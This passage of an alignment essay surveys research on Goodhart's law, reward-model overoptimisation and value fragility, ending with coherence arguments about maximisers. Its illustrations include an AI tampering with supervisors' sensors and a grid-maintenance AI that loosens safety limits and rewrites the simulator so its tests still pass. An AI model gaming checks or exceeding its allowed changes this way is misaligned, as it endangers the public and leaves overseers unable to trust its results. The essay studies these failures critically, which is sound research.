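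Compactness fails in another of Neth's examples, where the budget for happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*) is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. The AI spends the whole budget on beauty, which is also the best plan for people, because a unit of beauty uses no more of the budget than a unit of happiness and is worth twice as much to them.

Neth has two objections to relying on this condition. One is that it is too weak to guarantee a loss, because the theorem tells us only what would happen if the floor were low enough. In the original example, Compactness holds and people who start with 2 of each feature still gain. (It is a fragile gain, since a floor of −0.3 for beauty would turn it into a small loss.)

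The other objection is that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. Neth replaces *x* + *y* with

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*x* + *y*))),

which ranks all states in the same order but always stays between 0 and 1. Compactness now fails, yet the AI makes exactly the same choices, and people who start with 3 of each feature still end up somewhere they like less. I think this second objection is the more serious one for value fragility.

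Value fragility predicts a future worth almost nothing, so a theorem that assumes outcomes can get worse without limit fits that prediction poorly.

### Short of the best, or worse than today?

Neth proposes two other conditions. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if every state that is best for people keeps at least one omitted feature above its floor. A maximiser drives all the omitted features to their floors, so it can't reach any of those states, and people get less than the best they could have had. In the example the loss is about 2.4. Neth points out that it would be worth giving up anything less than this to learn the true goal and maximise that instead.

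Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every reachable state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. The maximiser must then leave people worse off than they are now. People who start with 3 of each feature meet this condition, because their present state is worth 6 and no reachable state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. People who start with 2 of each don't meet it.

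Neither condition requires precise numbers. Minimal Balance requires knowing only which states are best, and Actual Balance requires knowing only how states compare with the present. Neth finds both plausible and gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might accept slightly less significant papers in return for many more, but no number of papers would make up for all of them being insignificant.

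Actual Balance is much harder to satisfy when the AI is powerful, because it must hold for every state the AI could reach, including states with far more of everything else. We can see this by enlarging the budget in Neth's example while keeping people's starting true utility at 6.

| Budget | Best possible | After maximising happiness | Loss against the best | Change from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
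| 20 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.4 | −1.8 |
| 100 | 11.3 | 6.6 | 4.7 | +0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 37.9 | 19.9 | 17.9 | +13.9 |

With more resources, the AI that ignores beauty falls further short of what was possible, but it also leaves people better off than they are today, because happiness is good even without beauty. But no amount of resources could make up for losing something like consciousness, so Actual Balance is most convincing for features that everything else depends on.

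A larger budget also doesn't help if the proxy contains nothing people want. Neth notes that the proof about omitted features still holds when people care only about *x* and the AI only about *y*. For example, smiles and happiness usually occur together, but if they compete for the same resources, an AI that maximises smiles will reduce happiness to its minimum.

### One wrong entry

A goal can also include everything people care about and still be wrong about particular outcomes, like the goal that overrates tampered sensors. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who check that an AI's values agree closely enough with human values before deploying it. The paper calls the AI's values catastrophic if, as the AI's power grows without limit, the AI is certain to end up in the states people value least, whatever optimisation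 method it uses.

In the simplest example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Each train can go straight or turn, and they crash if both turn.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about every safe setting, but because it is a maximiser, it chooses the setting with the highest number in its own column, and that setting crashes the trains.

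The same construction works in any world with a finite number of states, as long as people don't value all states equally and don't rate any state as 1. It copies the human values but changes the value of the worst state to 1. The result differs from human values in only one state, so a test that tolerates even one disagreement can let through a catastrophic goal. Confirming complete agreement means checking every setting, which soon becomes impractical because each extra switch doubles the number of settings. With 40 switches there are more than a trillion, and a check of a million settings chosen at random would have less than one chance in a million of including the one whose value was changed.

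The result changes if people do rate some states as perfect. The AI's values can't go above 1 in this model, so a crash it rates at 1 would only tie with a perfect state. The worst outcome is therefore certain only if the AI also rates every perfect state below 1. Cross and colleagues prove that if *m* states are perfect, and people's values take at least three different levels, a catastrophic goal must assign the wrong value to at least *m* + 1 states. If 100,000 states out of a million were perfect, a test that allowed up to 100,000 errors would exclude every catastrophic goal.

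This margin depends on a strict definition of catastrophe. Suppose people and the AI both rate letting the trains go straight at 1, and the AI also rates the crash at 1. The AI is then indifferent between the two settings and might just as easily choose the crash, but its goal no longer counts as catastrophic because it might choose the safe setting. The margin also depends on the upper limit of 1. If the AI could rate the crash at 1.1, one error would again be enough for a catastrophic goal.

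### A spike at the worst state

Most things in the real world vary continuously, and no test could require exact agreement about all of them. Cross and colleagues therefore consider a world described by any fixed number of continuous quantities, such as the positions of atoms in a box. An AI passes their test if, across randomly drawn states, its values stay within a set tolerance of human values in all but a small fraction of cases. The researchers prove that a catastrophic goal can pass however small the tolerance and the fraction are.

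To see how, suppose the state of the world is a single number between 0 and 1, and the test is equally likely to draw any of them. The AI's values must be within 0.02 of human values in all but one case in a thousand. One can build a catastrophic goal in three steps:

1. Start with the human values, but raise anything below 0.01 to 0.01 and lower anything above 0.99 to 0.99. No value changes by more than 0.01, which is within the tolerance.
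2. Find a state that people value at 0 and put a thin spike there, so that the AI's values climb to 1 within 0.0002 on either side.
3. Put a similar spike pointing down to 0 at some other state, so that the AI's values also cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

The two spikes together take up at most 0.0008 of the range, less than one part in a thousand, so the goal passes. But the state the AI ranks highest is now the one people like least. Perfect states don't prevent this, because the first step moved them all slightly below the top of the spike. Thinner spikes would pass a stricter test. Checking the worst state itself wouldn't help much either, since a spike right beside it could lead to an outcome almost as bad.

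The earlier guarantee of a loss of at most 2ε doesn't apply here, because the test limits only how often large errors occur. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a more general bound, and a simple version of it shows which errors matter most. If *f* is true utility and *g* is the proxy, then

*f*(best) − *f*(chosen) ≤ [*f*(best) − *g*(best)] + [*g*(chosen) − *f*(chosen)].

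This follows because the AI chooses the option with the highest *g*, so *g*(chosen) is at least as high as *g*(best). The first bracket is how much the proxy underrates the best option, and the second is how much it overrates the option the AI chooses. At the railway junction the first is 0 and the second is 1, so the loss can be at most 1, and it is 0.9. A proxy can therefore underrate many good options without doing much harm, provided it rates one of them fairly, but overrating a single option can be ruinous.

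### Everything included, but at the wrong rates

Suppose an AI's goal included every feature people care about, and the AI always preferred more of each. It could still disagree with people about how much of one feature to give up for another. Cross and colleagues call such a goal a tradeoff proxy.

The outcome then depends on the frontier, the set of states in which no feature can increase without another decreasing. An AI whose goal favours more of every feature always ends up there, because from any other state it could increase one feature without decreasing another. Cross and colleagues also prove the converse. If the set of feasible states is bounded, then for each point on the frontier, some tradeoff proxy ranks that point above every other feasible state. The worst possible outcome of maximising such a proxy is therefore the worst point on the frontier.

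In Neth's example, the frontier is the curve on which happiness and beauty use up the whole budget. Its worst points are the two ends, where true utility is 4.25, which is still 64 per cent of the ideal. The worst possible tradeoff proxy therefore does exactly as badly as a proxy that ignores beauty altogether, but only a large error makes it do so. An AI that maximised a weighted sum of happiness and beauty would give up all beauty only if it valued happiness at least 19 times as highly. If it valued happiness twice as highly, it would still achieve 97 per cent of the ideal.

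These figures depend on the curve. On a straight frontier such as *x* + *y* = 5, an AI that valued happiness 1 per cent more than beauty would give up all the beauty. People who wanted a balance of the two could lose a great deal, though people who cared only about the total would lose nothing. Cross and colleagues describe an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. One end of its frontier has the largest possible number of meals and no satisfaction, and maximising some tradeoff proxy leads there.

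For a tradeoff proxy to produce the worst feasible state, that state has to be on the frontier. This is possible if people's aims conflict completely. For example, if every acre of an island must be either forest or farmland, every way of dividing the land is on the frontier, including the one that people hate most. Usually, though, resources can be wasted, and a state in which everything is wasted is worse than anything on the frontier. At the other extreme, if happiness and beauty didn't compete at all, the frontier would be a single point with the most of both, and every tradeoff proxy would lead to it. Cross and colleagues regard both extremes as unnatural. In between, the same error in a goal can do very little harm or a great deal, depending on what is feasible.

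### Would training find such a goal?

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic goals exist, but not that training would produce one. They acknowledge this limit, describing the goal with the spike as not particularly natural. They expect that most natural goals that pass a strict test would be well aligned.

To calculate the danger, one would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible goal. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, so one could assume that simpler goals are more likely, but a goal's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. Cross and colleagues point out that choosing the language can make a given goal's probability as high or as low as one likes. In a short note, *Formalizing the fragility of values*, their research group, Dovetail, guesses that a non-trivial fraction of the imperfect goals AIs would actually acquire would lead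 to catastrophe under plausible amounts of optimisation, and that another non-trivial fraction would lead to good outcomes.

The spike looks artificial, but this is only partly reassuring, because a goal that overrates tampered sensors has the same effect and could come from ordinary human ratings. A real error also only needs to make some bad state, not necessarily the worst one, look better than all the good ones.

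Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to prove something stronger, that almost any goal people could specify would be unsafe for a sufficiently capable maximiser. They ask how much information about people's values a goal must contain to be safe. For comparison, they use an AI that knows nothing and so does little good or harm, and a very capable AI that maximises a random goal, which they expect to do far worse. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V* between the two. Let *b* be the value that the random goal achieves, plus a small allowance for its variability. The safe goal must then contain at least

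(1 / *p*) · *D*(*V*, *b*)

bits of information about human values. Here *p* is the greatest chance, for any single outcome, that a capable AI could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. *D* is a standard measure of how different two probabilities are, and in typical cases it grows with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome.

Dividing by *p* is necessary because the AI may be unable to bring about any particular safe outcome. If it can bring about only one outcome in a million, its goal has to cover about a million safe outcomes to be likely to include one the AI can achieve. Marklund and colleagues discuss an AI that maintains a company's software, and suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes of data and that a safe goal might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

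But the formula gives such enormous totals only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or *p* is extremely small. If *V* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits, so with *p* at one in a million, the goal needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That minimum is not prohibitive, though a safe goal might need much more.

The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Then learning that a healthy child is good wouldn't help in judging a healthy child in a red hat. Marklund and colleagues also give a version that groups similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement stays just as large if all the outcomes in a group are achievable or unachievable together. That condition seems doubtful for large groups, because an AI that can't bring about one exact future with healthy children can probably bring about another. The theorem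 is a serious warning about goals that don't generalise, but people's values have a lot of structure that an AI could learn.

All the theorems about catastrophic goals also describe where optimisation ends up, not how quickly it gets there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot improves its proxy for ever, and Cross and colleagues let the AI's power grow without limit. Neth notes that nothing follows about the speed without further assumptions. If all states start out equally likely, one of the optimisers that Cross and colleagues describe chooses each state with a probability proportional to *e*^(*kg*), where *g* is the AI's value for the state and *k* is the AI's power. At the railway junction, it crashes the trains 25 per cent of the time when *k* is 0, 70 per cent when *k* is 10 and almost always when *k* is 100. If there were 40 switches, and the AI rated the one fatal combination of settings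 at 1 and every other combination at 0.9, *k* would have to reach about 277 before a crash was as likely as not.

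## How does the outcome change as optimisation gets stronger?

Real systems stop short of the limit those theorems describe, and a flawed goal is often useful at first. In the call centre, a chart on the wall and the threat of dismissal both pushed staff towards the same measure, but the chart helped customers and the threat hurt them. The sharpness of the line between helpful and harmful pressure depends on how true utility changes between those two levels of pressure while the score keeps rising.

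### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure is the mildest kind. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height. Height and skill are only loosely related, so the tallest candidates will tend to be less skilled than their height suggests. Suppose a proxy equals true utility plus independent noise, and utility and noise are normally distributed with the same spread. An option that scores 10 points above average on the proxy then has an expected true utility only 5 points above average. One that scores 20 points above average has an expected true utility 10 points above average, so selecting harder still helps.

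Causal failure happens when acting on a measure breaks its link with the goal. For example, a model of wind speeds may show where to put windmills, but it becomes less accurate once there are enough windmills to slow the wind. An AI tampering with its supervisors' sensors is another example. Adversarial failure happens when someone with different aims exploits the measure. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

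Extremal failure happens when selection reaches cases unlike those in which anyone checked the proxy. Suppose the quality of an answer *L* words long is *L* − *L*²/1,000. For answers of up to 50 words, the second term subtracts at most 2.5 points, which is easy to mistake for noise, so a proxy trained on these answers would favour longer ones. But quality peaks at 500 words and falls back to zero at 1,000. If the second term were *L*²/10,000, short answers would look almost the same, but the peak would be at 5,000 words.

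That decline is gradual, and very careful measurement of short answers could reveal it. But Manheim and Garrabrant also describe changes of regime, where the relationship changes at a boundary. For example, wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Even a perfect model of the wind near the ground would fail above that layer, and no amount of data from within the layer would show where it ends. *Embedded Agency* treats extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure because it involves a sharp change in behaviour as a system grows.

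### An experiment with a stand-in for people

Developers often train a network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then push a language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Finding out when this starts to do harm would take a huge number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true utility.

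The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then used two methods to optimise a 1.2-billion-parameter language model from OpenAI's GPT-3 series against each proxy. One was to generate *n* answers, with *n* as high as 60,000, and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning.

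To measure how far the language model had moved from its original behaviour, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *Q* is the original probability of an answer and *P* the new one, then

KL = the sum over all answers of *P* · log(*P* / *Q*).

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If a model used to give a particular answer 1 per cent of the time and now always gives it, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. Picking the best of *n* answers gives a divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000.

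Gao and colleagues wrote *d* for the square root of the divergence, and found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

- Best of *n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n* sampling, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at *d* = α/(2β) and the gain there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log *d* − β, so the peak is at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1) and the gain there is β times that distance. The formulas also give the gain at any other distance as a share of the peak gain.

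| *d* as a multiple of its value at the peak | Best of *n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 3 | −300% | −30% |

Both curves are almost flat near the peak. Going 10 per cent past it loses 1 per cent of the gain for the best of *n* and about half that for reinforcement learning. It is also hard to go far by picking among answers, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. If the peak came at the best of 100 answers, losing the whole gain would require picking the best of about 5 million. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit, since each step of training builds on the last. Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so training for twice as long roughly doubles *d*.

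These smooth curves are averages over many questions, and results for single questions are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored nearly four times as high as the sponge and the gold model scored far lower. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

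Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, α stayed almost constant as the proxy grew while β fell, which moves the peak outwards. If α/β rises from 3 to 4, for example, the peak is 2.7 times as far away. A larger language model didn't reach its peak sooner, which is mildly reassuring about more capable optimisers, though this result comes from only two model sizes.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the downturn mainly to extremal failure. It also warns that the models it tested were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could. The curve for the best of *n* was chosen after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. But fitting α and β requires gold scores, and nobody has a gold model of human values.

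### What newer models have changed

Later research has found similar declines under other training methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes them in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Removing the explicit proxy therefore doesn't prevent the decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reviews evidence that combining several reward models reduces overoptimisation without eliminating it.

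Retraining the proxy on fresh judgements helps more in theory than in practice. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a new proxy for each, should add β*d* log *k* to the gold score, which would make the peak *k* times as high and put it *k* times as far from the starting model. The formula assumes that every round goes as well as the first, but the studies in the survey found that the gains shrink from round to round. The amount of data behind each proxy also matters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the position of the peak as depending on the number of human comparisons, and examines how far developers should let a model move for a given number of comparisons.

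As optimisation gets stronger, true utility may rise and then fall, but this now looks like one possibility among several. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists it alongside three others: true utility may improve steadily, fall and then rise, or get worse from the start.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an experiment on legal reasoning in which the proxy rewarded surface features of a model's answers. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed around zero. Training lengthened the answers to the limit without improving them. Optimising this proxy did not help even early in training, so stopping sooner would have saved only computing time.

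### When rare errors take over

Whether true utility eventually falls depends heavily on the proxy's largest errors, even if they are very rare. Suppose the true value of a system's answers follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy score equals the true value, except that one answer in a million, regardless of its quality, gets a random bonus of between 1,000 and 2,000 points. The system generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

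| Number of answers | Chance that the winner has a bonus | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1.8 |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

At first, selecting from a larger batch finds better answers. Once the batch is large enough to include an answer with a bonus, selection picks the answer with the biggest bonus, and its quality is no better than average.

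Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a value larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Wealth is heavy-tailed, since a few people are thousands of times richer than average, while height is light-tailed. The errors in this example behave like heavy-tailed errors over the range in the table.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the tails of the distribution of errors in the proxy reward can decide the outcome, even when developers penalise KL divergence to keep a system close to its original behaviour. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes true utility grow without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a system can earn an enormous proxy reward with almost no divergence and no gain in true utility.

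For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*³. Errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. A system that produced them once in a thousand answers would raise its average score by more than 1 point, with a divergence of about 0.013. It could get the same improvement by producing errors above a million once in a million answers, and the divergence would fall to about 0.00003. A penalty on divergence would have little effect, because nearly all of the system's answers would be unchanged.

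Kwa and colleagues then looked at the tails of two open-source reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings from a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best of these in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. This is good evidence against an easily exploited heavy tail in these two models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

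If reward models have light-tailed errors, the fall in the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiment needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on the quality of the answer. Suppose a proxy isn't biased in favour of any level of quality and is exact for very good and very bad answers, but makes large, light-tailed errors about answers within one standard deviation of the average. Nearly all the highest scores then go to middling answers that the proxy overrates, so the winner's true value stays at or below one standard deviation above the average, however strong the selection.

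### Flat, falling or sharply falling

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how different tails affect the way true utility changes as selection gets stronger. They mostly assume that errors are independent of true utility. When true utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow an exponential distribution, true utility rises and then levels off. In their example where both follow normal distributions, it keeps rising. When errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern, it rises, falls sharply and ends up where it would have been with no selection.

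The fall occurs because errors of this kind, when they are large enough to lift an option to a given high score, tend to overshoot that score in proportion to their size. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same score, so if it gets there, it tends to overshoot by more. The very highest scores therefore go disproportionately to poor options.

When a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, even a high correlation with the true goal gives little protection against strong optimisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that at a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, their approximation suggests that the proxy would stay informative until selection reached about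 one option in 50 billion. Heavy-tailed errors can also be harmless if true utility has a heavier tail, because extreme scores then mostly reflect extremely good options.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a website that recommends content to a user. The measure of the user's satisfaction underestimated how addictive the content was, but its correlation with the true measure was 0.8. Out of 100,000 versions of the recommendation algorithm, the best had a true score of 56,539. The version that the faulty measure ranked highest had a true score of 986, less than 2 per cent of that. This toy model shows that an algorithm can create large errors by changing the people it serves, though they don't offer it as strong evidence about real websites.

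In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption of independence and sorted the possible results by what happens as selection becomes ever stricter:

- No Goodhart effect: the proxy stays informative, and true utility approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the proxy stops distinguishing between the top options, but true utility still approaches its maximum.
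- Weak: true utility stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: true utility falls to its minimum.

They found that normally distributed errors are benign even if they depend on true utility, as long as true utility varies more than the errors do. If it doesn't, more selection can do harm from the start, even without a heavy tail. For example, if true utility has a variance of 1, the errors have a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, true utility falls by an average of a quarter of a point for each extra point of score.

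Their example of the strong effect has heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest where true utility is lowest. True utility can't go below zero, and its expected value approaches zero as the required score rises, faster when the tail is lighter. In one version, doubling the required score cuts expected true utility to a quarter, and with a lighter tail it cuts it to a sixteenth. How steeply true utility falls therefore depends on which outcomes the proxy overrates as well as on the weight of the tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the worst outcomes have the heaviest tails, the expected loss can be unlimited.

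### How many bits would a safe goal need?

Marklund and colleagues derived the minimum amount of information that a safe goal must contain when an AI has unlimited optimisation pressure. Their threshold for catastrophe lies between what a robot with random, untrained settings would do and what a superintelligent robot maximising a random goal would do. The untrained robot would fall over, leaving people roughly where they were before any AI acted, while the superintelligent one would rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

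One example is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with a goal based on the number of outages and the results of simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The AI loosens the limits to reduce outages and rewrites the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent AI could hardly have got its changes accepted, let alone done this much damage.

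With a safety threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.001, the measure of difference in their formula is

0.5 · log₂(0.5 / 0.001) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5 / 0.999) ≈ 3.98 bits.

The total is this figure divided by the attainability, which is the greatest chance that a capable AI could bring about any single outcome. Halving the attainability therefore doubles the total.

| Attainability | Minimum information | Storage |
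|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 4,000 bits | 500 bytes |
| One in a million | 4 million bits | 0.5 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 4 billion bits | 0.5 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 4 trillion bits | 500 gigabytes |

A judgement about which of two answers is better provides at most one bit of information, so Gao and colleagues' 100,000 comparisons would be enough only if attainability were at least about one in 25,000. If it were one in a trillion, everyone alive would have to make about 500 comparisons. But language models also learn about people's values from ordinary text. A trillion words with one relevant bit per thousand words would provide a billion bits, enough to meet the minimum if attainability were about one in 250 million.

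The theorem's assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about any other makes a much bigger difference. Suppose instead that 100 yes-or-no features describe each outcome, and that an outcome is good exactly when ten particular features have the right settings. About one outcome in a thousand is good, as before. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten features and 1,024 ways to set them, so 54 bits can specify the goal exactly. An AI that already knew its goal had this form would need no more information than that, however unlikely it was to achieve any particular outcome.

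In Marklund and colleagues' version of the theorem for groups of similar outcomes, the totals stay large only if all the outcomes in a group are achievable or unachievable together. If each outcome independently had a one in a million chance of being achievable, a group of ten million would almost certainly contain at least one achievable outcome, and the minimum would fall from 4 million bits to about 4. Human values are more complicated than ten switches, and similar outcomes often do become impossible together, so the true minimum is presumably somewhere in between. But that range is so wide that we can't use the theorem to determine whether a safe goal is feasible without a theory of how human values generalise.

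It also assumes that people fix the goal before the AI learns which outcomes it can achieve, so the goal has to cover a long list of fallbacks. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the AI keep consulting people instead. People would then have to judge only the available outcomes, which should take far less information.

### Enough pressure, but not too much

Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result about limited optimisation pressure, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The AI starts from uninformed, harmless behaviour and shifts towards plans with high proxy scores. As at the railway junction, the probability of each plan grows exponentially with its score, at a rate λ that measures the pressure. However little information the designers can provide about people's values, there is a proxy and a λ above zero with which the AI does better on average than the uninformed behaviour.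 The result requires only that the best uninformed plans sometimes differ in true value.

The proof uses a proxy that equals true utility multiplied by a tiny number, plus independent noise. Very weak optimisation for high scores favours good plans slightly more often than bad ones, and is too weak to concentrate on any plan that the noise overrates. The average improvement must therefore be positive at first, though it may be very small.

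Outcomes can worsen quickly as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose half of an AI's plans are worth 0.4 and half are worth 0.6, and the proxy scores these correctly, but one plan in a billion is worth nothing and gets a score of 1. With λ at 0, the AI picks at random, and its chosen plan is worth 0.5 on average. That average is 0.60 when λ is 20, 0.59 at 40, 0.30 at 50 and 0.01 at 60. If the bad plans were a thousand times rarer, the λ at which the AI has an even chance of choosing one would rise only from about 50 to about 67.

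Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a useful amount of optimisation pressure exists for some proxy, but not for the proxy that developers have. In the legal experiment, for example, the true reward never rose by a useful amount. The law supports limiting an AI's optimisation, but it doesn't specify how much is safe.

### Seeing the fall coming

The proxy score rises both before and after true utility peaks, so developers need a separate measure of true utility to find the peak. With such a measure, the search may be fairly easy, because *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* finds that true utility has at most one turning point for the methods it studies. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computations for one kind of heavy-tailed error suggest that true utility can rise, fall and rise again, although they caution that the numbers may be unreliable.

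The proxy's scores sometimes show that something is wrong. In the random-bonus example, the winning score would jump from about 4 to over 1,000, which would be easy to notice. Developers can also check a proxy for heavy tails without knowing true utility, as Kwa and colleagues did. But if errors depend on quality, true utility can still decline even when the proxy's scores look ordinary.

Some falls are much sharper than others. On Gao and colleagues' curve for the best of *n*, raising *d* 20 per cent above its value at the peak loses 4 per cent of the gain. With the random bonuses, going from the best of 100,000 answers to the best of 10 million also raises *d* by about 20 per cent, but loses the whole gain. Researchers who had tested that system only up to the best of 10,000 would have seen steady improvement and could reasonably have expected more.

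They could have looked for the bonuses directly, but they would have needed about 3 million randomly chosen answers to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Even then, this method can find only errors that the system can already produce. If an AI can't yet reach its supervisors' sensors, people will find no examples of tampering, however many of its answers they inspect.

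## Would an advanced AI be a maximiser at all?

The first premise of the argument for catastrophe is that the AI is a maximiser. Ngo doubted this in his debate with Yudkowsky, and an AI that wasn't a maximiser might never convert anything. The best-known argument that a capable AI would be a maximiser comes from economics and concerns what happens to agents whose choices are inconsistent.

### From consistent choices to a utility function

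In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses among options, including gambles, as if it were maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions.

- Completeness: between any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, it likes tea at least as much as water.
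- Independence: if it prefers tea to coffee, it also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.
- Continuity: if it ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, it prefers some gamble between tea and water to coffee, and prefers coffee to some other such gamble.

The numbers come from the agent's choices between gambles. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday to a dinner and a dinner to nothing. We can set the holiday at 1 and nothing at 0. If the agent is indifferent between the dinner and a 30 per cent chance of the holiday, the dinner is worth 0.3, and the agent will give it up for a 50 per cent chance of the holiday. The agent needn't calculate any of this, as long as its choices fit the numbers.

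The theorem gives no reason for an agent to meet the conditions, so writers turn to the money pump argument for one. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, and will pay £1 for each swap. It starts with an apple and £100. After three swaps it has an apple again and £97, and after 33 such rounds it has an apple and £1.

Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that an agent escapes such "vulnerabilities" only if its choices maximise expected utility. In his view, a machine able to improve itself would notice that it was losing resources for nothing and repair its preferences. Yudkowsky similarly argues that enough optimisation, whoever does it, removes behaviour like paying a cent to throw a switch and another cent to throw it back. In this debate, a coherence theorem is a result said to show that an agent that avoids such losses must act as if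 it maximised expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's post *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) attacks this claim and collects more than a dozen versions of it, including Yudkowsky's description of the theorems as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure".

### A utility function for anything

In a 2018 post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that such theorems predict very little, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history in which it makes those twitches and 0 to every other history.

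The same trick works for the agent with the fruit. The philosopher Adam Bales points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that it might value a banana most at one o'clock, a carrot most at two and an apple most at three, in which case it would get exactly what it wanted each time it paid. So "this AI will maximise expected utility" rules out no behaviour unless we assume some limit on what the AI could care about. Bales suggests that AIs might have fairly simple utility functions, but that claim needs its own evidence.

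Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied to Shah that coherence arguments still push agents towards goal-directed behaviour, which means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This seems right for an agent that already cares about outcomes. If it cares which fruit it ends up with, going round in a circle is a loss by its own standard, so it has a reason to change, whereas a twitching robot that doesn't care about outcomes has no such reason.

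Shah's position is similar. In a comment on Thornley's post *There are no coherence theorems*, he says that one can't argue for AI risk from these theorems alone, because one must also explain why the AI would be goal-directed. He thinks there are plausible arguments for that, but not from coherence.

### Preferences with gaps

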